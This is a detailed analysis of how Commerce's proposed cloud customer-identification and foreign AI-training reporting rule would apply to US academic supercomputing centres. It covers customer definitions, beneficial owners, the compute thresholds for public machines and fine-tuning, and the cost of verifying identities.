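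The purpose of the rule supports counting the user as the customer, at least when the user is outside the investigator's university. The 2021 order required Commerce to cover sub-lessees as well as direct customers. If only the investigator counted, one American professor could give any number of people abroad access to a cluster without the centre identifying any of them.

The most sensible reading is probably that a university is the customer for its own staff and students, just as a company is for its employees, while an outside collaborator with a personal login is a separate customer. The proposal does not state this, however, so to be safe a centre would have to treat every user abroad as a possible foreign customer.

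If the investigator were the centre's only customer, sharing her allocation with a colleague in Lisbon would bring her close to being a reseller, which would make her a provider too. Read literally, the proposal would then require her to have her own Customer Identification Program. Commerce is very unlikely to have wanted that, which is another reason to treat the collaborator as the centre's own customer.

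### Beneficial owners of a university

Even an American university's account is exempt only if all the university's beneficial owners are also U.S. persons. This condition makes sense for companies because anyone can set up a shell company in Delaware, which counts as a U.S. person no matter who is behind it. The provider therefore has to look for the people who own or run the company.

Nobody can own 25 percent of a non-profit or state university, because neither has shares. That leaves the test of substantial control. Commerce did not define that term and asked for comments on it. A university president has a good deal of control, but the trustees can dismiss her. One trustee out of thirty has very little. At many state universities, the governor appoints much of the board and might fit the term better than the president or any trustee.

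The Treasury dealt with this problem in its 2016 rule on banks' corporate customers, which has similar tests of ownership and control. Banks had to identify someone in control of a non-profit corporation but not its owners, and the rule excluded American government bodies. Commerce's proposal has neither exception.

In practice, most American universities would have no foreign beneficial owner. A centre could conclude that no individual meets either test, or it could name the president, who almost certainly lives in the United States and is therefore a U.S. person. A university might have trouble if, for example, the chair of its board lived in London and was not American. The centre would then have to decide whether chairing a board amounts to substantial control. If it did, the university's account would stay under the rule, even if the chair had never used the centre's computers.

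The test could have more effect on individual research projects than on whole universities, because projects often add co-investigators while universities rarely acquire new owners. The definition of a beneficial owner refers to control over a customer, but other parts of the proposal refer to beneficial owners of an account, and one provision would require customers to tell the provider when they add any.

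The definition of an entity includes the words "group" and "subgroup", which might allow a research project itself to count as the customer. On ACCESS, a co-investigator can request more computing time and add users, so a co-investigator in Lisbon could then have substantial control over the project. That would make her a foreign beneficial owner and bring the whole project under the identity rules. A student in Lisbon who only submitted jobs would not have that effect. This reading is strained, because a research project usually has no legal existence of its own and the university signs contracts for it. But under any other reading, the beneficial-owner test would have little effect on an academic machine.

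### Students and travellers

The table shows the most likely result for six kinds of user or project, assuming there is no foreign beneficial owner and the foreign students, researchers and investigators have neither American citizenship nor a green card.

| Case | If the institution is the customer | If the lead investigator is the customer | If each user is a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign student on a US campus | Not foreign | Not foreign | Not foreign |
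| The same student, home for the summer | Not foreign | Not foreign | Probably not foreign |
| Co-investigator abroad, added to a US project | Foreign only if her own university signs | Not foreign | Foreign |
| Student at an overseas branch campus | Not foreign, if the campus is legally a branch | Not foreign, if the investigator is in the US | Foreign |
| Foreign university with its own allocation | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |
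| US investigator running a job for a foreign partner | Not foreign | Not foreign | Not foreign |

If each user is a customer, the hardest case is the student who goes home. Suppose the doctoral student from Ohio flies to Mumbai in June and logs in from her parents' house. She is no longer located in the United States, so on a literal reading of the definition she became a foreign person when she left. Commerce did not define "located", but it could avoid this result by reading the word as "living".

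Her account would probably stay outside the rule anyway. The provider determines whether a customer is a U.S. person before opening the account, and the student was in Ohio at the time. According to the preamble, such an account would come back under the identity checks if it gained a foreign beneficial owner or if all or part of it were resold to a foreign person. A trip abroad is not one of these events. The proposal also requires periodic checks that customers' information is still accurate, but her account is exempt from them.

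This has some strange results. The student would have been a foreign customer if she had asked for her login in July, from Mumbai, before starting her degree, but not if she asked in September, from Ohio. If she moved back to India for good after graduating but stayed on her adviser's project, she would still be using an account that was exempt when it was opened.

Commerce may have noticed part of the problem. It asked for comments on what providers should do when a foreign person uses an account that has been inactive for more than two years. It also asked about deleting the data of customers whose accounts are "accessible exclusively by U.S. persons", which suggests it cared who could use an account as well as who opened it. But the proposed text has no rule about later access from abroad.

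Travel must be common among users of a large centre, although figures are hard to find. In 2024, graduate students made up 32 percent of NERSC's users and postdocs another 19 percent. Together they numbered about 5,900, and temporary visas and moves between countries are common in both groups. NERSC had users in 46 countries, but its summary doesn't include the number outside the United States.

The former student is less of a problem on ACCESS than under Commerce's text. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) requires all users to have an institutional email address that matches their stated affiliation, and people without an affiliation can no longer join a project. A graduate who left Ohio would need to join a new institution before the project could make further requests with her as a member.

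### Collaborators abroad and branch campuses

Whether foreign collaborators use an American machine depends largely on which programme allocated the time. ACCESS allows and encourages such collaborations. The principal investigator can add colleagues who live abroad, as long as American researchers make a substantive intellectual contribution.

ACCESS (2025) updated its rules in October 2025 to comply with NSF policy. No user may now be associated with a state sponsor of terrorism, or with an organisation on the export-control Entity List or any of several other government lists. These include the Defense Department's lists of Chinese military companies and of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to research security. ACCESS said it would close existing accounts that broke these rules. The centre that owns a machine may restrict foreign collaborators further.

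Checking a name against these lists differs from what Commerce proposed. A researcher at an ordinary university in Lisbon would pass the list check, and ACCESS would admit her. But she would still be a foreign person, and if each user is a customer, the centre would have to verify her identity under the proposal.

The NAIRR pilot has a stricter rule. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* opens the programme to US-based researchers and educators at US-based institutions. Everyone on a project, not just the lead investigator, must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). Citizenship matters for only a few of the machines. These requirements are close to Commerce's definition of a U.S. person, so a NAIRR project should have very few foreign customers on any reading. The main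 exception is again the travelling student, who can work for an American university while staying with her parents abroad.

ACCESS and NAIRR both allocate time on Jetstream2, which Indiana University runs. A professor could add a colleague in Lisbon to an ACCESS project but not to a NAIRR project on the same GPUs. The university would therefore have foreign users to consider under ACCESS but almost none under NAIRR.

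A branch campus abroad that is legally part of an American university is a U.S. person, but a student from the host country who studies there is a foreign person. If the university is the customer, all of the branch's students can use the machine without identity checks. If each user is a customer, the centre would have to verify the identity of every student there who is neither an American citizen nor a green-card holder. A campus that is separately incorporated under local law would itself be a foreign customer.

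On ACCESS, people at an overseas branch campus mostly appear as additional users. Projects that involve only people from that campus are not eligible, and the lead investigator should normally be at the American campus. A university sets the rules for its own cluster and may treat students at both campuses alike. If it does, it could still argue that it is not offering a product to a third party.

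### Foreign universities and foreign partners

A foreign university that wins its own allocation is the simplest case. It is a foreign customer because it makes its own agreement with the centre and is organised under foreign law. This would be true even if the scientist in charge were an American citizen or the whole team moved to the United States for the project. The centre would also have to ask for the names of the university's beneficial owners, which a public university in any country would find hard to provide.

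This can happen on some of the largest machines in the country, because INCITE accepts applications from foreign organisations. For 2027 it will allocate up to 60 percent of the available time on Frontier and Aurora, mostly in awards of between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. Each Frontier node has four GPUs, so an award in that range is equivalent to running from about 230 to just over 900 GPUs continuously for a year. A few foreign winners could matter more to Commerce than hundreds of foreign collaborators with small accounts on campus clusters.

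A harder case is an American investigator who runs a job for someone abroad. The identity rules require only the customer's identity. The investigator and her university are both U.S. persons, so the account does not count as foreign, and the foreign partner never has to identify himself.

The training report has broader wording and would apply to a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. One of Commerce's examples is an American company that agrees to train a model for a foreign one. The investigator's job could fit that wording if the model was large enough. But section 7.302(d) exempts an all-American account from every other rule in the subpart, including the training report. Read literally, the exemption would remove the reporting requirement in many of the cases that Commerce seems to have added "for, or on behalf of" to cover.

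Commerce probably meant the training report to apply despite the exemption in section 7.302(d). Elsewhere, the proposal would exempt a provider with a good anti-abuse programme from the identity rules but expressly keep the reporting requirement. Section 7.302(d) has no such statement, so a university facing a penalty would have a fair argument that its account was exempt from reporting too.

ACCESS already refuses time to an investigator who has no substantive role in the project and is only a proxy for a foreign researcher. Its rules allow an American to do real work on a joint project, but it is then unclear whom the model is for. If she has agreed to train a model and hand it over to a laboratory in Lisbon, she is training it for that laboratory. But if the two groups publish the model together, it is for the laboratory only in the sense that it is for everyone who downloads it. None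 of Commerce's examples resembles a joint scientific paper, since they all involve corporations with agreements or investments between them.

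## Which training runs would have to be reported

A centre that counted as a provider would have to report a training run only when a foreign person's model was large enough. The only threshold the government ever set covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and were trained on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ of them a second. No university cluster comes close. Among the American public machines built or announced so far, only Solstice, which the Energy Department plans for Argonne, could clearly host such a run.

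But that test was a stopgap, and it lapsed when President Trump revoked the order containing it. The proposed rule's own definition of a large model sets no computing-power threshold. Read literally, it could cover much smaller training runs, including small adjustments to a model someone else trained.

### The definition of a large model

Section 7.308 of the proposal would require a report on any transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result ..." the training of a large AI model with capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples of these capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets, tricking people into giving up their passwords, and spreading disinformation. The model must also meet the technical conditions for a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical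 parameters of concern".

Biden's 2023 order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and is useful for many purposes. The model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that stop ordinary users from reaching those abilities.

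This description was hard to meet in 2023, but it is easier now that anyone can download general-purpose models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The list of capabilities excludes few models, since any model that writes fluent English can write a deceptive email. BSA complained that "technical parameters of concern" was too vague to apply, and asked Commerce to use a fixed amount of computing power instead.

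Commerce intended to define the threshold more precisely later, in interpretive rules. Agencies use these to explain a regulation and can issue them without inviting comments, so Commerce could have changed the threshold quickly as the technology developed. It said it might, for example, set a condition based on the computing power used in a model's initial training. It also called these determinations "binding", which is questionable because courts generally hold that an interpretive rule cannot create new duties by itself.

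Commerce does not appear to have published any such conditions. Until it finalises the rule, there is nothing to interpret.

Under the definition, a model counts if it meets the published conditions, but other models are not expressly exempt. The preamble suggests that Commerce meant the conditions alone to determine which models count. If Commerce finalised the text without them, a centre would have to judge for itself whether a physicist's language model could help a hacker.

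### When a centre would have to report

A provider would have to report a covered transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it. Commerce took the definition from its export regulations, where knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. A centre would therefore not have to inspect every job, but choosing not to read users' applications would not exempt it from reporting.

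This standard would affect public centres differently from companies. BSA told Commerce that cloud providers often cannot see what their customers are doing, and that many have promised by contract not to look. A national centre, by contrast, learns about a project from its application. If a foreign university applied to train a huge language model on Frontier, the laboratory that runs it would know months before the first job ran. On a campus cluster where a professor can add a colleague to her group, the staff might know only that 64 GPUs had been busy for a week.

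A "transaction" means any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed". Free computing time has value, so giving it to a researcher would still count as a transaction. Although the definition covers proposed transactions, a centre would probably not have to report an application that it rejected, because the preamble refers to transactions that a provider knows it "will engage" in or has engaged in.

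Commerce gave four examples of covered transactions:

- A foreign company agrees with an American provider to train a large model on the provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train a large model.
- An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign one. The model is too small to count at first, but changes during training give the American company reason to believe that it will qualify.
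- An American company trains a large model for a foreign one on equipment housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report it, not the owner of the building.

The third example fits academic work best, because research projects often change direction. A team might receive computing time for a small model, get good results and ask for ten times as much. The centre would then have to reconsider an allocation that it had correctly treated as exempt. The fourth example suggests that hosting Empire AI's machines on its campus would not by itself require the University at Buffalo to report.

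The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. The provider would have a duty to report only once it knew of the transaction, so the sensible reading is that the 15 days begin then. Otherwise, a centre that discovered a large run a month after it began would already have missed the deadline. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

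The report would identify the foreign person in much the same detail as the identity rules require, and would add the place from which the training request came. It would then describe the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- the training practices, including the type of AI accelerator (the GPU or similar chip)
- how the customer stores and protects the model's weights, which are the parameters that anyone would need to copy the model
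- any security incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to model weights or source code

A centre could easily supply the dates and the type of chip, but it would have to calculate the number of operations. It would have to ask the researcher for the last two items, and a visiting postdoc may not know about every security breach at her home university since 2022. BSA made the same objection for companies, and suggested that foreign customers report directly to the government while providers only check that they have done so.

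BSA also argued that the reports would break the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that restricts what providers can tell the government about their customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant. That objection is probably weaker for universities, because the relevant parts of the Act apply to services offered "to the public", and a campus cluster open only to approved researchers may not qualify.

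### The interim test

Biden's order gave a temporary test that would apply until Commerce set its own conditions. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), section 4.2(c) treats a model as potentially useful for hacking if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It requires more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which are calculations on whole numbers or on numbers with a decimal point.
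2. It is trained on a cluster in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

The order used the same figures for a separate duty on American AI developers, but that duty applied if either the model or the cluster met its threshold. It also had a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold never applied to the report on foreign cloud customers.

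The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, gives agencies some tasks similar to those in Biden's order and creates a category of "covered frontier models". But the paper describes the new oversight as voluntary, so the order does not replace the training report.

Commerce came closest to a detailed test in a separate proposal about American developers, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It kept the figures of 10²⁶ and 10²⁰, raised the network speed to 300 gigabits a second and no longer required the machines to be in one building. Under the proposal, multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, and the cluster's speed is measured "without sparsity". Chip makers often advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip many of the numbers because they are zero,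 which doubles the figure.

The September proposal's definition of a company expressly includes "academic institutions" and "research centers", whose status the January proposal left open. But Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and called all of them well-resourced technology companies, so it evidently did not think that any university exceeded them.

### How far public machines are from the thresholds

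The calculation is easiest to follow for Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024. At the 16-bit precision commonly used in training, an H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that:

9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour

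10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million GPU-hours

The cluster threshold uses the theoretical maximum, so there is no reduction for waiting. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s.

A research project with 5,000 GPU-hours could perform about 7 × 10²¹ operations, about 14,000 times too few to require reporting. Even a whole campus cluster falls far short. The table applies the same method to larger machines, using the manufacturers' 16-bit speeds without sparsity and assuming 40 percent efficiency for all of them. That efficiency is probably higher than the AMD and Intel chips in Frontier and Aurora would achieve.

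| Machine | GPUs | Share of the 10²⁰ speed threshold | Time for the whole machine to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetstream2 | 360 Nvidia A100 | 0.1% | 71 years |
| Empire AI Beta | 288 Nvidia Blackwell | 0.6% | 12 years |
| HiPerGator (2025 upgrade) | 504 Nvidia B200 | 1.1% | 7 years |
| Horizon | about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell, as announced | 9% | 11 months |
| Frontier | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 14% | 7 months |
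| Equinox (announced) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 23% | 4 months |
| Aurora | 63,744 Intel Max | 53% | 8 weeks |
| Solstice (announced) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 225% | 13 days |

Horizon, the newest national academic machine, was paid for by the NSF. It opened to early users at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in November 2026 (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). It could pass 10²⁶ operations only if the centre gave the entire machine to one project for most of a year. Frontier, Aurora and Equinox could do it in less time, but all three are below the speed threshold at 16-bit precision, so no run on them would meet the interim test.

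Solstice, which Argonne announced in October 2025 with the smaller Equinox as a joint project with Nvidia and Oracle, would pass both thresholds. A single user could perform 10²⁶ operations with about 3.5 percent of Solstice's capacity over a year. INCITE's largest usual award on Frontier, 2 million node-hours, is about 2.4 percent of that machine's yearly capacity. If Argonne allocated Solstice the way INCITE allocates Frontier, a single award to a foreign university could come close to 10²⁶ operations, and a somewhat larger one would exceed it.

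The Energy Department is adding other machines besides Solstice as it expands its computing under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme on AI for science (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The programme's first supercomputer, Lux, is now running at Oak Ridge (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Lux would need about 40,000 of AMD's MI355X chips to reach 10²⁰, and it is unlikely to have that many because it is the forerunner of a larger machine, Discovery. The department also plans two machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (Department of Energy, 2026, *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners*). Mission is for classified work, so foreign researchers are unlikely to have access to it.

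Whether a machine exceeds the threshold depends on the numerical precision at which its speed is measured, which neither the order nor the September proposal specifies. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. Argonne advertised 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity and is about nine times the 16-bit speed. Without sparsity, Equinox would reach about 9 × 10¹⁹ at 4-bit precision, just under the threshold. Aurora's theoretical peak speed already slightly exceeds 10²⁰ for 8-bit whole-number operations. Argonne could reply that the order refers to speed "for training AI", and that hardly anyone trains large models with 8-bit whole numbers. That is a good argument for Aurora today, but developers have been moving towards lower precision, and Commerce would need to specify one to make the threshold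 workable.

The biological threshold of 10²³ operations would be much easier to reach. A cluster of H100s needs about 70,000 GPU-hours to perform that many operations, and HiPerGator's new GPUs could do it in under three days. If Commerce added this threshold to the report on foreign customers, campus clusters could easily reach it.

### The largest models trained on public machines

Few academic groups train large models from scratch. One of the largest complete models trained on a public machine is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They used Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia chips that are roughly as fast as H100s. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

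A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For Apertus this gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Apertus therefore used about one-sixteenth of the interim threshold. The largest commercial runs well exceed it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 80 times as many as Apertus. The largest models of 2026 have probably used more, but there is no comparably firm number for them because the leading companies rarely publish such figures.

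Public projects are also growing. In 2022 an international group of researchers used the French public supercomputer Jean Zay to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens. That took about 4 × 10²³ operations. Apertus used about 16 times as many three years later, and another 16-fold increase over the next three years would reach 10²⁶ in about 2028. Two models, both European, are weak evidence of a trend, but public projects may not stay far below the threshold for long.

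In the United States, a large INCITE award could already support a model not much smaller than Apertus. Two million node-hours would yield about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations on Frontier under the same assumptions, and about 1.4 × 10²⁵ on Aurora, which has six GPUs per node. The threshold is about 23 times the Frontier figure and 7 times the Aurora figure. INCITE is therefore the existing American programme in which a foreign university could come closest to a reportable run.

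### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Most academic work on large models starts with a model that a company has already trained and released. Researchers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. A historian might do this to make a model better at reading medieval Latin.

The proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Fine-tuning clearly fits this definition, and Commerce's September 2024 proposal, which uses the same definition, adds fine-tuning as an example. It is less clear whether fine-tuning a large model for a few hours counts as "the training of a large AI model".

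Take Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. It has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so only those count in the rule of thumb. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a researcher in Lisbon fine-tunes it on an American campus cluster, using a billion tokens, or perhaps ten thousand books:

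6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

She would need at least sixteen H100s to hold the model in memory, but the work would take only about 135 GPU-hours at 40 percent efficiency. Even if her code were several times less efficient, the job would fit easily into a 5,000-hour allocation.

Her run would not have to be reported under the interim test. It is about 500,000 times too small, and even with Moonshot's original training added, the total is less than a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations. Under the order, a model counts if it "requires" more than 10²⁶ operations, but it is unclear from this wording whether the original training should be added. If Commerce added it, any later adjustment to a downloadable model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train would pass the first threshold, however small the adjustment.

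The second threshold might still exempt her, because a campus cluster cannot perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That assumes the test applies to the cluster she uses, not the one on which the company first trained the model. This is the more natural reading, since the report is about a transaction with the provider that runs her cluster.

Without any numerical test, the university might have to report her to Commerce within 15 days for fine-tuning Kimi K2 on medieval Latin. The model has far more than tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data and serves many purposes. If someone could also easily modify it to find and exploit software flaws, it would meet the definition of a large model, and fine-tuning it would count as training one.

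A rule that covered only training from scratch would miss the more likely threat, because a hacker would find it far cheaper to fine-tune a downloaded model. But the hacker could do this on a few rented machines abroad, and reports on thousands of harmless academic projects would be a poor way to find the hacker.

Commerce's September 2024 proposal counts the operations in each training run. It treats fine-tuning as training, but a run is reportable only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Either approach would exempt the researcher in Lisbon. The January 2024 text contains neither test, and Commerce would need to add one before the reporting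 duty could work on an academic machine.

### More efficient training and pooled allocations

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued after Biden signed his order in October 2023, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations then would need about 4 × 10²⁴ by December 2026, roughly what INCITE's largest usual award provides on Frontier.

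The estimate is rough. Epoch AI put the halving time at between about 5 and 14 months, and at 14 months the figure would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵, more than such an award provides on either Frontier or Aurora. But DeepSeek's V3 model is a real example of the same effect. The Chinese company trained it with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and it competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024. On paper, one large INCITE award would have been enough to train it, and the interim test would not have required a report.

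Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability using a fraction of the computing power, and the interim test does not combine the computing power used to train the two models.

BSA, which asked for the 10²⁶ threshold, admitted that it would miss powerful smaller models. It also warned that providers could wrongly flag jobs that aren't AI training, because they often cannot tell what a customer is using so much computing power for. A huge job on Frontier could easily be a simulation of the climate or of an exploding star. A public centre should be better able to tell simulations from AI training, because it has the project's application.

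Researchers could in principle combine several allocations to get more computing time, but they would be unlikely to reach the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 14,000 allocations of 5,000 H100-hours, or 23 of INCITE's largest usual awards on Frontier. INCITE's entire share of Frontier for 2027 is only about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Allocations on several machines would also fail the speed test, which requires a single cluster in a single data centre.

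Pooling would matter more if Commerce lowered the threshold as training methods improved. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, three large INCITE awards on Frontier or one on Aurora would be enough to reach it. A team could also begin training at one centre, save the model and continue at another, so that neither centre's records showed the total computation. The proposal does not specify whether to add such runs together. It would cover a transaction that became large after "a development or update in the arrangements", but a centre could act on this only if it knew about the work done elsewhere.

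An allocation programme is better placed to notice training split across machines. ACCESS knows when a project exchanges credits for time on several machines, and reviewers often ask applicants what other computing time they have. Under the knowledge standard, if a centre read in an application that half the training had already taken place elsewhere, it could not ignore that half. A centre without that information would have nothing to report, even if its machine performed the operation that crossed the threshold.

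## What compliance would require of a computing centre

Public computing centres already ask users who they are, and the Energy Department's laboratories check foreign users fairly closely. To comply with the proposal, most centres would have to collect better evidence of identity and keep it for longer. Commerce's figures suggest that this would cost a centre with 300 new foreign accounts about $29,500 in its first year, but they leave out some of the work.

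Suppose a GPU centre at a private American university serves researchers around the country and opens 3,000 accounts a year, including 300 for collaborators abroad. Suppose also that it counts as a provider, that each collaborator abroad is a customer, and that Commerce has not exempted it for having an anti-abuse programme (ADP). It has no foreign resellers, so section 7.303, which covers them, does not apply.

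### Writing the programme and collecting the data

The centre would first need a written customer identification programme (CIP). Section 7.302 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal would let providers match the programme to their size, services and risks, so a university would not need the same system as Amazon. But every provider would have to explain in its CIP how it tells U.S. persons from foreign ones, what information it collects, how it verifies identities and how it protects the records.

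The centre would have to check all 3,000 applicants, because it could not otherwise know which 300 were foreign. This should be easy for people at American universities, since a current job or place there is good evidence that they are located in the United States and so are U.S. persons. The centre would still have to do "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a U.S. person, so having applicants tick a box would probably not be enough.

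It would then have to collect more from each foreign customer:

| Information the proposal would require | What an academic centre is likely to have |
|---|---|
| Full legal name | A name, often as the user typed it |
| Home or business street address | The user's institution, but not always a street address |
| Places from which the customer will use the service | Only what login records suggest |
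| Means and source of payment | An allocation or grant number |
| Email address | Yes, usually an institutional one |
| Telephone number | Often |
| Internet (IP) address, date and time of each login | Usually, in security logs |
| Beneficial owners, if the customer is an organisation | No |

Collecting basic contact details would not be a problem. ACCESS's *Privacy Policy* lists names, affiliations, email addresses and phone numbers among the data it stores, and its *Acceptable Use* policy requires users to keep this information "current, valid and verifiable". TACC is stricter about email than Commerce's proposal, which would accept any address. Since 6 January 2026, TACC has required an address from an approved institution. It bars gmail.com, yahoo.com and qq.com, and deactivates accounts that use them.

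The payment requirement fits academic computing badly. A card number helps investigators because the issuing bank has already identified the cardholder, but a researcher with a free allocation pays nothing. The Commerce Department would also accept a "customer identifier" or "transaction identifier", so the centre could reasonably enter the project's allocation number. However, that number would lead investigators only to the American professor who won the computing time, and not to a collaborator in Lisbon.

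Recording logins should be easier, since centres already do this for their own security. NERSC warns users that it monitors all activity on its systems and may keep copies of network traffic indefinitely. If 300 foreign users each logged in once a day, the logs would grow by about 110,000 lines a year, which is very little data.

Jetstream2 is a harder case because its users have administrator rights over their virtual machines. A user can create logins for other people, and the centre may not know who they are. The proposal refers to IP addresses used for "access or administration" of the account, so a record of who manages the virtual machine might be enough to comply. An investigator would probably want to know about the machine's other users too.

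SIIA objected to continuous logging on legal grounds, borrowing the words "install or use" from the federal law on pen registers, which are devices that record whom someone communicates with but not what they say. That law lets providers keep such records to run and protect their own services, so ordinary security logs are probably lawful. A centre that logged users only to satisfy Commerce would have a weaker defence.

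Academic centres have almost no equivalent of the ownership check. The closest is Idaho National Laboratory's *High Performance Computing* policy, which refuses access to companies that sanctioned countries own or control. Staff therefore have to consider who owns or controls a company, but they can do that without identifying every individual who holds 25 percent of it. This gap would matter if the University of Lisbon were the customer, but not if the customer were an individual collaborator, because a person has no owners.

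### Verifying a user's identity

The centre would have to verify each foreign customer's identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. Commerce did not list acceptable documents or define the other methods, but it asked for comments on whether to refer providers to NIST's digital identity guidelines.

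Oak Ridge National Laboratory already has a procedure that would almost certainly meet this standard. For certain resources, users must prove their identity before the laboratory activates the electronic token they log in with. Its *Instructions for completing the Notary Token Verification Form* require the user to appear in person before a notary with a passport, driver's licence or other government photo identification. The notary compares the photograph with the user and records the document's number and the user's address and date of birth. The user then posts the original form to the laboratory.

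However, the notary must hold a licence from an American state, and the laboratory makes no exceptions to the in-person meeting. A researcher in Lisbon would struggle to meet these requirements. The procedure works best for people in the United States, whose identities Commerce would not require the laboratory to verify.

Other centres rely more on the principal investigator. At Argonne, ALCF's *Account Sponsorship & Retention Policy* requires whoever approves an account to confirm the applicant's identity, and warns approvers not to "rubber stamp" applications. The policy that ACCESS asks users to accept also makes investigators responsible for "properly vetting users" on their projects. Penn State ICDS's *ICDS-ACI-P030 Access Control* (2020) lets a faculty member sponsor any number of accounts on the campus cluster, and makes that faculty member responsible for all of them.

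An investigator who has worked with someone for ten years knows that person's identity better than a clerk looking at a scanned passport. But she may know a new collaborator only through email, and she is not a neutral judge of someone she wants on her project, so her word alone probably would not satisfy Commerce. Written confirmation of employment from the collaborator's own university would be more convincing. There is a precedent for this kind of evidence, since the banking rules that Commerce used as its model already let banks check a customer's references with other financial institutions.

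A university login is also useful evidence of identity, because the university has normally checked its staff and students before issuing one. According to ACCESS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people can log in to ACCESS with their university credentials through a service called CILogon. But CILogon also supports Google accounts, which are much weaker evidence. The centre would have to check which kind of login an applicant had used and, if it came from a foreign university, how carefully that university had identified her.

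Under NERSC's *Account Policies*, staff vet each prospective user, which generally takes less than a week, and the investigator then approves the person for the project. NERSC may ask users for supporting documents. If these checks establish identity as well as eligibility, NERSC could meet the duty mainly by writing down which evidence it accepts and recording each decision.

Energy Department laboratories also have separate checks on foreign nationals. At Argonne, these users need ANL-593 paperwork, which expires. The investigator must approve its renewal, and the laboratory disables the account if the paperwork lapses. ALCF (2026) restated the investigator's role in a May addendum to its access agreement. Some laboratory rules apply only to people on site. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* limits a staff member who supervises visiting researchers to ten foreign nationals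 on site at a time. The proposal would treat all of these visitors as U.S. persons.

Sanctions screening is also common, but it does not verify a user's identity. Jetstream2 blocks connections from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea. The National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado generally admits foreign nationals, whether they connect from the United States or abroad, but its *Appropriate Use Policy* excludes anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list. A person who gives a false name will usually pass a check against a list, and a virtual private network can disguise the country they are connecting from. Screening would still be of some use, because Commerce expected providers to check customers against government lists of known hackers.

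A computing centre's existing identity checks are strongest for people at American institutions, who mostly need no verification under the proposal. The centre would have to do the most work to verify outside collaborators, whom it may know only through an investigator and an email address.

### When verification fails

Some of the 300 collaborators would fail the first check, perhaps because of an expired passport or a name spelled differently at work. The CIP would have to specify when the centre refuses an account, whether an applicant may use the machine while staff look into the problem, and when staff close an account they still cannot verify. It would also have to provide redress for honest people who fail the check or whose identity someone else has used.

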